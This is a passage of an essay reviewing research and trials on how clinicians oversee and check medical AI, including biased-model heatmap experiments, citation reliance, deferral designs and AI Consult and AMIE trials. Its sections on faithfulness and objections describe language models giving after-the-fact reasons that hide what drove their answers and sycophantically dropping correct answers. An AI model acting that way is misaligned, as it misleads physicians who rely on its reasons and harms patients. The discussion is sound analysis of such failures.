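In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each of three common causes of the condition was, in two cases without AI and six with it.

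In three of those six cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the age-biased model's heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

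| Change from 73.0 per cent accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have undone the harm from the biased predictions.

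Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Here, they had to recognise colour over the bones as a warning about the model. The woman's film would be harder to interpret, because a blank area behind the collarbone looks the same whether the program detects shadows there well or always misses them.

### Later evidence on explanations

Other studies find that adding an explanation to an AI's result makes little difference on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another experiment it describes,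 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two kinds of highlighting and reported more understanding and trust, though greater trust helps only if the AI is right.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared information about the AI's overall performance with two kinds of reasons for its advice on each patient (feature weights and similar cases). Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, so the reasons did not improve sensitivity more than the performance information did. Similar cases can also confuse people. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, seven of ten participants found a prediction of lung cancer relapse confusing or misleading when it was shown with examples of other patients.

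*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing attitude to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice. Explanations had less consistent effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, includes an experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the same review links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

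The most informative recent experiment concerns citations, which a physician can in principle check. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and writes an answer with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of that answer, and could then change their own answers.

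Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

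Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a source supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Following supported answers is a good habit on average. When most of the physicians rating a question judged that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. The habit fails when a source appears to support a wrong answer, for example because a guideline passage is accurate but applies to a different kind of patient.

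The experiment cannot show that the citations caused the physicians to defer, because every physician saw them. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may also have been more inclined to see support in its sources. The numbers in the bottom row are small. On the other hand, these physicians had to rate every source, so they probably read the sources more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

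### How often physicians ask

In all these experiments, the reasons appeared whether or not the physician wanted them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a classification of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. In the most common arrangements, the AI gave its output before or after the person made a judgement. Arrangements in which people asked the AI for help were less common.

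Researchers have published little on how often physicians ask for reasons in routine work. The health professionals in the triage simulation hardly used the explanations, and the Norwegian clinicians asked no questions when the first prediction matched their own. Some clinicians may see no need to ask. A physician interviewed for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* was content to know little about how a warning score worked, because the score was only one more piece of data. Physicians also ignore much of the information they receive without asking, including 49 to 96 per cent of medication alerts, according to figures cited by Van Cauwenberge and colleagues.

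Reading an AI system's reasons takes time. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on feature weights and more than 30 seconds on the slowest kind of explanation. At 17 seconds per film, a radiologist with forty films would need more than 11 extra minutes to read the explanations.

An experiment that always displays reasons can overestimate the benefit of giving physicians a right to request them. Suppose reading the reasons leads physicians to catch 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs. If they requested reasons for one wrong output in ten, they would catch only two more per 100.

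The value of asking for reasons also depends on when physicians ask. Suppose a radiologist asks only when he disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question. If the AI is wrong, he is already right, so its reasons can at most stop him from giving up a correct judgement. To catch mistakes he shares with the AI, he would have to read its reasons for some outputs he agrees with.

Even physicians who read the reasons may not use them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which doctors rated explanations of an AI's advice on treating sepsis at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the advice. Researchers can test whether clinicians read explanations by giving them faulty ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for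 insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the weights among a patient's features without telling the clinicians. The test used only ten cases, but its design would suit a larger trial.

### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A language model can give reasons that are true of the patient but did not influence its answer. Researchers call reasons *faithful* if they match what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises the evidence that many are not. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing cues can steer a model's answers without the model ever mentioning them in its explanation. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justify their answers after the fact without a planted cue, at rates that vary widely between models.

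Afolabi and colleagues tested the faithfulness of a model's reasoning on medical questions by removing one step at a time. They counted a step as a cause of the answer only if removing it changed the answer. This is a better test than asking the model whether it used the step, but it can miss real causes. If a cough and weight loss would each be enough to make the model recommend a scan, removing either one alone doesn't change the recommendation, even though it depends on having at least one of them.

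*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and found that consistent answers, or agreement on an answer, can hide different or after-the-fact reasoning. A physician who gets the same diagnosis by asking three times, or by asking three models, therefore still can't tell whether the stated reasons produced it.

An AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. How much this matters depends on what the physician uses the reasons for. If the AI points to a shadow behind the collarbone, the radiologist can look there and check whether it is real. It makes no difference to this patient whether the shadow produced the rating, since a good argument is useful however the AI reached its answer.

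The faithfulness of a program's reasons matters when someone uses them to judge the program. Suppose a program's stated reason for rating a film normal is that the lungs are clear, but the rating depended mainly on the patient's age. The radiologist checks the lungs, agrees and concludes that the program assesses lungs well. The department then lets it decide similar films without a physician, and it misses cancers in younger patients. The radiologist could not have detected the problem from that one film, because its lungs were clear.

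An unfaithful reason, meaning one that did not produce the program's answer, also makes the program harder to correct. Refuting a reason that did produce the answer should change the answer, but when a physician refutes an unfaithful one, the program may give the same answer with a new reason.

### When the physician objects

A physician can also test an answer by arguing with it, as with a colleague. This works only if the model changes its answer only when there is good reason to. AI researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to go along with its user's views.

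In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI tended to repeat diagnoses that physicians had already given it. This is only indirect evidence of sycophancy in medicine, because the physicians were not objecting to an answer from the AI. To test directly how a model responds to objections, researchers would object to answers they know to be right and answers they know to be wrong, without adding new facts, and count how often the model withdrew each kind.

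Suppose a physician objects to 100 of a model's answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. If the model withdraws 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the share of right answers among those withdrawn is still 60 per cent, so the physician learns nothing from a withdrawal. The physician also learns nothing from objecting if the model withdraws every answer or none. If the model withdraws 6 right answers and 36 wrong ones, 86 per cent of the withdrawn answers are wrong, and objecting becomes a useful test of whether an answer is right.

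Sycophancy would be most dangerous when the physician is wrong. Suppose the program flags the shadow in the woman's lung and the radiologist wrongly replies that it is an old scar. If the program apologises and agrees, he may be more confident than if he had never asked, and the record will show that he and the AI reached the same conclusion. He already had final authority and didn't need the program's agreement, but he has lost a second opinion that might have stopped him from dismissing the shadow.

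The model should still change its answer when the physician adds a relevant fact, such as that the patient has coughed up blood. A fair test would therefore include objections both with and without new facts.

### Passing on a case with arguments for and against

A deferral system can give reasons when it hands over a case. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, point out that ordinary deferral leaves experts without help on the cases the machine classifies as risky, while experts may rely too much on a ready-made decision. They propose that the machine offer guidance and leave the decision entirely to the expert.

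Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that combines deferral with written arguments. It classifies reports of spinal MRI scans by whether the patient has a narrowing that could press on the nerves. When its classification is uncertain, it passes the report to a person, along with the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

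In one example, the argument for the diagnosis was that the report described a narrowed opening at the base of the spine and a compressed nerve. The argument against was that the report never named the condition at that level. The system concluded that the condition was possible and gave it a probability of 60 per cent. A reader can check both arguments against the report in a few seconds, and would probably notice that the argument against concerns only the report's wording. This is a weakness of the fixed format, which requires an argument on each side even when one side has almost no support.

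The probability is less dependable. Strong and colleagues compared the figure the model writes with one that a small additional program calculates from the model's internal state. On average, the written figure differed from the actual frequency of the condition by 27 percentage points, and the internal figure by 1 point. With a measure better suited to rare conditions, the differences were 23 and 8 points. In the pilot study, the system used the internal figure to select which cases to pass on, so a person who reads "60 per cent" in the guidance sees the less reliable figure rather than the one that caused the deferral.

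In the pilot, twenty biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 cases the system was least certain about. They saw the guidance only if their first answer differed from the system's. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the system alone. They changed their answers more readily when the system was right than when it was wrong.

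That last result suggests that the arguments helped people distinguish good advice from bad. But participants may also have already felt less sure of their wrong answers, and so changed them more easily. No group learned that the system disagreed without also seeing its arguments, so the pilot can't separate the two explanations. It also gave no guidance when a participant and the system had made the same mistake.

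Sporsem and colleagues describe a more cautious design by the computer scientist Tim Miller, called *evaluative AI*. The system presents evidence for and against several options and recommends none of them. For the woman's film, it might list what suggests an old scar and what suggests an early cancer. The radiologist would have no recommendation to follow blindly, but he would need more time, so the design suits difficult cases better than a long list of routine films.

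### What an answer must let the physician check

Physicians can use a reason to control the outcome only if they can check it against something other than the AI's own account. Hanne could replay the seconds of video that had raised the predicted risk. A reader of the spinal report could find the sentence about the compressed nerve. If the AI cites a source, the physician must be able to open it and check that it says what the AI claims and applies to this patient.

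The physician also needs to know what information the program used. If it never received the request form, he must weigh the cough himself. If it did, he should be able to change an entry and rerun the program to see whether the rating changes. Rerunning it takes longer than reading a written explanation, but the result doesn't depend on whether that explanation is accurate.

Some errors can't be detected from the program's reasons in a single case, so the answer should also include its record on similar cases. For the woman with the cough, a useful answer might be that the program used only the image, that the collarbone hides part of the right upper lung, and that the program has missed three of the last ten cancers found in that position. The hospital would have to collect those figures beforehand. The radiologist could read them in a few seconds and would know where to look.

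## Clinical trials of systems that share cases with clinicians

Experiments with written cases can measure how often physicians catch an AI's mistakes, but no patient's health depends on the answers, so it takes studies in clinics to measure what happens to patients when an AI and a clinician share the work. It helps to compare these studies by who allocated the cases, who made the final decision, whether clinicians could ask for reasons, what the researchers measured, and whether the result is evidence of control.

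### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI program gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two.

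A fixed rule based on the score determined whether a second radiologist read the images, but a radiologist still decided about every woman. A wrongly low score makes a cancer easier to miss. A woman whose cancer scores 4 gets no second radiologist, and the first probably sees no mark on the image either, because the same program produces both the scores and the marks.

The trial's final results concern *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers include those that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible.

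Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it was not. AusDoc's headline overstates this result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the 12 per cent difference, which could therefore easily be due to chance. That article's headline also gets the direction wrong, since the interval cancer rate was lower with AI.

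*AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* (epocrates) reports a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and a specificity of 98.5 per cent in both groups. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without. This is consistent with the 29 per cent increase in detection from an earlier analysis. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that increase along with a 44 per cent reduction in reading workload.

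Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding about 75 more cancers at screening, and little came from having about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. AusDoc also reports 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21 per cent fewer large ones. These reductions would matter more to patients than the overall reduction, but each percentage is based on a few dozen cancers.

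This is a strong result for a screening programme short of radiologists, but it is weak evidence of physician control, because none of these outcomes measures how often a radiologist rejected a false mark or found a cancer that the program had scored low. The unchanged specificity suggests that radiologists did not simply accept every false mark, but specificity would also stay the same if the program made few false marks. Because the trial introduced the score and the marks together, it cannot separate the benefit of allocating cases from the benefit of advice.

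### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read each examination, and each could choose whether to use AI for it. *Nationwide real world implementation of AI for cancer detection* covers 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Inside Precision Medicine explains that the program analysed every woman's images but showed its results only to radiologists who opened the examination in the AI-supported viewer. According to *PRAIM Studie*, a radiologist who did not use the viewer did not see the AI's results, even if the other radiologist did. The second opinion was therefore more independent than if both had seen them.

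The choice resembles case-by-case delegation, but the radiologists were only deciding whether to consult the AI. They kept final authority over every examination.

The viewer had two features, which put the AI's opinion at opposite ends of the reading:

- **Normal triaging.** The program tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, before the radiologist had formed a view.
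- **Safety net.** If a radiologist judged an examination free of cancer and the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* shows a white square around the suspicious region.

Like the graph in the Norwegian study of infants' movements, the square shows where to look and leaves the radiologist to judge for herself.

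The safety net offers no protection when the program tags a cancer "normal". No alert follows, and the radiologist has less reason to look closely. EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study* reports that radiologists spent less time on examinations tagged normal. This accounts for most of the time saved and is sensible if the tags are reliable, but it also means that how closely radiologists read those examinations depends on the program whose errors they are supposed to catch.

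Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The study was observational, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report with the AI viewer, so the groups depended on the radiologists' choices. Radiologists who chose the viewer more often may have been better readers, or may have used it for different kinds of examination. EMJ also cites a retrospective estimate that the approach could cut workload by 56.7 per cent, which nobody has yet achieved in a trial, and says the effect on interval cancers needs further research.

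What happened after each alert is better evidence of radiologists' control than the detection rate, because a radiologist who recalled every woman with an alert could produce the same rise in detection, with more false alarms.

### AI Consult: a warning when something looks wrong

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see most of the patients. They are not physicians, but train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. The AI checks the work of clinicians who often have no senior colleague to ask.

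*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often ignored correct feedback. The second version runs in the background and checks each part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, when the clinician finishes it. It shows green for no concern, yellow with a bell that she can open or ignore, or red with a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. Each response includes a rationale and a suggested action, and she can leave her decision unchanged.

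In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half its clinicians in 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Their notes were also longer, and the raters could see only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Raters who judged the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

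The program also checked the control group's visits without showing anyone the results, so the researchers could compare the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. The rate was initially 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were changing little in response. Penda then coached its staff, appointed champions in each clinic, and sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group.

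The tool might have achieved little without that campaign, but the campaign also penalised clinicians who overruled a red alert for a good reason, because doing so worsened their scores. Such reasons must have been fairly common. The physician raters found a treatment error in 68.1 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and a diagnostic error in 46.2 per cent of those that ended with a red alert about diagnosis. The raters therefore judged that more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no clinically meaningful error, although each counted as a failure to respond under their managers' target for clinicians.

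One clinician complained that the program kept giving a red alert for an injection, even after the clinician had documented that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In terms of the tracking condition, the program received a relevant reason and did not change its output. Final authority mattered here because the clinician could give the injection anyway.

In another case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in the study's first weeks. The program had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

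### The randomised result from Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial, run between April and July 2025, designed to test whether AI Consult benefits patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. An expert panel decided which patients had experienced treatment failure within 14 days.

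| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment may have reversed the direction because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics (one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and that a small one remains possible.

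Experts who reviewed records from 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. However, better-justified treatment may not speed recovery, especially if most patients would have recovered anyway.

Two weeks is also a short time to look for benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If a clinician had sent the child home, the harm might have appeared long after a 14-day follow-up ended.

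The most useful data on control come from 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel reviewed. The panel judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate was therefore 23 per cent, or 80 per cent if partly following the advice counts as an override.

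The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. Even if these included all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the advice, 521 of the 805 departures from it would still be unjustified. The clinicians had the final say and often used it, but in the panel's view mostly to disregard sound advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, and closer to Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

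The panel may not have known everything the clinicians knew, such as what a patient could afford or had refused. The program sent alerts only when it detected a possible error, so for clinicians, following an alert meant reversing a decision they had already made. The 42 poor alerts are too few to establish how well clinicians resist bad advice.

Unlike Penda in its earlier campaign, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of AI Consult. A trial that combined the tool with Penda's coaching might find a larger effect on patients. It would also have to count how many correct decisions clinicians abandoned to clear a red alert.

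### g-AMIE: the physician edits a draft

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text. In *guardrailed* AMIE, or g-AMIE, the interview and the medical decision are separate steps. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The system asks about symptoms and history but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice.
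2. It then drafts a medical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the draft beside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Nothing reaches the patient as medical advice until the physician acts, so this is Level I in the AMA's classification. The physician can check the note against what the patient wrote. She cannot question the system about its reasoning, but the draft includes a justification of the diagnosis, which physicians often deleted to shorten the note.

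The test used actors playing 60 scripted cases. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews under the same restriction on giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know whether a person or an AI had done each interview, so the label "AI" could not influence them. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study.

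Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Reviewing the human interviewers' work was slightly faster, probably because their notes were shorter. In follow-up interviews, several physicians said that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort.

The overseeing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of cases. They reported no clinically significant reason to edit it in 55 per cent. Independent physicians then judged the results, and were much less satisfied with the oversight:

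| Independent judgement of g-AMIE cases after oversight | Share of 60 cases |
|---|---|
| The overseeing physician made an appropriate decision | 50.0% |
| The physician had not edited the message appropriately | 43.3% |
| There was not enough information to send a message | 6.7% |
| Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis | 6.7% |
| Edits reduced the quality of the diagnosis | 21.7% |

By these ratings, editing improved about four diagnoses and made about thirteen worse. The same physicians' edits tended to improve diagnoses from the human interviewers. g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, so edits had less room to improve them and could more easily make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the difference.

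The figures do not prove that the physicians' judgement was worse than the AI's, because nobody had trained the physicians for the task and the raters may have wanted different things from a note. Some edits had purposes that a diagnostic quality score does not measure, such as telling a patient when to seek urgent help. Edits improved the follow-up plans but made the choice of tests worse. Physicians generally corrected details that the AI had made up, which they could check against the transcript.

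The transcript is less helpful when the AI has failed to ask a question. g-AMIE covered 64.2 per cent of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group. If it misses one, the physician can ask for another consultation, but she first has to notice that the question is missing, much as a radiologist has to notice a shadow that the program did not mark.

### AMIE with real patients

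*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who used a version of AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Patients received possible diagnoses from AMIE before any clinician had approved them, with a caution to discuss them at the appointment. The treating clinician received a transcript and a summary, then decided independently what to do. The researchers withheld AMIE's management plans from both patients and clinicians. The study is a follow-up to the AMIE work but did not test g-AMIE's draft-and-approve arrangement.

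A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it might harm the patient. None of the seven supervisors had to stop one, but supervisors clarified or corrected something on three occasions. This close oversight takes up a physician's time for the whole conversation. Vedadi and colleagues mention an intermediate arrangement, in which a general practitioner must rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over.

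AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of the 98 cases analysed. The final diagnoses were not fully independent of the list, because clinicians had access to it before the appointment and, in 52 cases, made the diagnosis by clinical judgement without a confirming test. If a clinician adopted a suggestion from the list, their agreement could count as accuracy for AMIE. In the 46 cases with a confirming test, AMIE's accuracy remained high but tended to be lower.

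In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported not having had a chance to review the transcript or summary. They still had final authority over treatment because they could examine the patient and decide, but they may not have corrected any errors in what AMIE had told the patient. g-AMIE's design delays the message to the patient when a physician lacks time, whereas patients in the Boston study had already read it.

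The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE. It shows that the conversations were feasible under supervision, but does not show that they improved care or that busy clinicians could oversee them without the live supervisor.

### DERM: discharge without a dermatologist

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can handle some cases without a physician. Clinic staff photograph a mole or other skin lesion through a magnifying lens, and the program classifies it as possible cancer or benign. In the autonomous version of the NHS pathway, a patient whose lesion is classified as benign may go home without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. This standing delegation depends on the AI's own output, as it would if a department reported chest films unread whenever an AI rated them normal.

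Before using DERM, staff must check that the lesion is one the program can assess, and send the others to a dermatologist. Some services have also had a dermatologist review benign results before discharge, which restores the physician's final authority but loses much of the time saved. In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM while services collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence was how well DERM performs on black and brown skin.

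Decisions to discharge patients are the hardest to check because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion they believe is harmless. A missed melanoma may come to light only when the patient returns or someone compares the discharge list with cancer records. A service that followed up only the lesions DERM flagged would find its false alarms but learn almost nothing about the melanomas it missed. Patients can help if they know that no dermatologist saw the photograph and which changes should prompt them to return, so that a physician can reconsider the decision.

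### Better outcomes without better control

The table compares the arrangements. In none of them could clinicians hold a conversation with the AI about its reasons.

| System | Who allocated the case | Who had the last word | Reasons available | What researchers measured | Evidence of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The AI's risk score chose one reader or two | Radiologists | Score and marks on the image | Interval cancers, sensitivity, specificity, workload | Weak: outcomes do not separate good overruling from good AI |
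| PRAIM | Two radiologists read each case and chose whether to use the AI | Radiologists | "Normal" tag, or a square around a suspicious region | Cancer detection, reading time | Weak from detection alone; responses to alerts are more informative |
| AI Consult | Clinicians saw every patient; the AI chose when to interrupt | Clinical officers | A rationale with each response | Errors in notes, treatment failure, responses to alerts | Direct: clinicians often departed from sound advice |
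| g-AMIE | The AI interviewed every patient and passed on every case | Overseeing physician | Draft justification and full transcript | Review time, edits, quality before and after edits | Direct, in simulation: edits did not reliably help |
| AMIE in Boston | Every participant spoke to the AI and then had an appointment | Treating clinician, but not over what AMIE told the patient | Transcript and summary | Safety stops, diagnostic accuracy, satisfaction | Weak: some clinicians had not read the transcript |
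| DERM | Staff screened for suitable lesions; the AI's result chose the route | The AI for benign lesions in the autonomous version | The classification | Mainly diagnostic accuracy | Depends on follow-up of discharged patients |

A trial that counts only the cancers found does not measure how much the physicians contributed to the result. For example, two hypothetical departments each find 80 of 100 cancers after introducing AI. In the first, the AI finds 80 and the radiologists approve whatever it proposes. In the second, a weaker AI finds 70 and the radiologists find 10 of the 30 it missed.

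The difference appears when the AI gets worse, perhaps because the hospital replaces a scanner. Suppose each program now finds 10 fewer cancers. The first department's total falls to 70. In the second, the AI finds 60, and if the radiologists still find a third of what it misses, the total is about 73. The second department finds about 7 fewer cancers than before, rather than 10, because its radiologists used their authority to catch some of the additional cancers the AI missed.

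Clinicians can also exercise final authority without reliably improving decisions. In Nairobi, clinicians freely accepted, altered and ignored the AI's advice, and the trial found no clear effect on treatment failure. A hospital might reasonably prefer the MASAI arrangement for its results while knowing little about how its radiologists handle the program's errors, but it should not cite those results as proof that the radiologists would catch the errors.

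A trial could test both by sorting real cases as Campagner and colleagues do, by whether the first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each correct. In breast screening this need not change anyone's care, because the program can store its result until the radiologist has recorded her own judgement. When the radiologist and the program had both cleared a woman, the trial could not fully assess whether they were right until interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, had been counted up to two years later.

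## Records from systems in use

A hospital that uses AI every day collects records on far more patients than a trial could enrol. The software logs its result, the signed report shows whether the physician agreed, and timestamps show when she opened and finished the case. Nobody has planted errors, and the physicians are treating real patients. But the records usually lack a correct answer for each case, which the experiments with planted errors had.

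### One override rate, two departments

An override rate adds together rejections that corrected the AI and rejections that spoiled a correct result. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that physicians reject, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject. Then

*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f*

The override log records only the total number of flags rejected, not how many were rejected correctly. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans as abnormal, 12 of them wrongly, and two departments each reject 12 flags, an override rate of 12 per cent. Radiologists in the first reject 10 of the wrong flags and 2 of the 88 correct ones, which leaves 4 errors. Those in the second reject 2 wrong flags and 10 correct ones, which leaves 20 errors, compared with 12 if they had accepted every flag.

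Timestamps can help show that a physician did not review a case, but they are less useful for showing that she did. A radiologist who signs a report two seconds after the image opens has not studied it, while one who takes ten minutes may have studied it or been interrupted by a phone call. The log also records an agreement when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. If both miss the shadow behind the coughing woman's collarbone, her film counts towards a low override rate.

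### Blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. At eight sites of an American health system, 389 radiologists signed the scans between 2012 and 2024. More than 30 per cent of untreated patients die, but a false diagnosis can also harm patients because the treatment, blood thinners, can cause bleeding.

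The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heatmap over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. A radiologist signs every report, so a physician always has final authority.

The table converts the published percentages for the period with AI into numbers per 1,000 scans.

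| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI did not | 16 | 878 |

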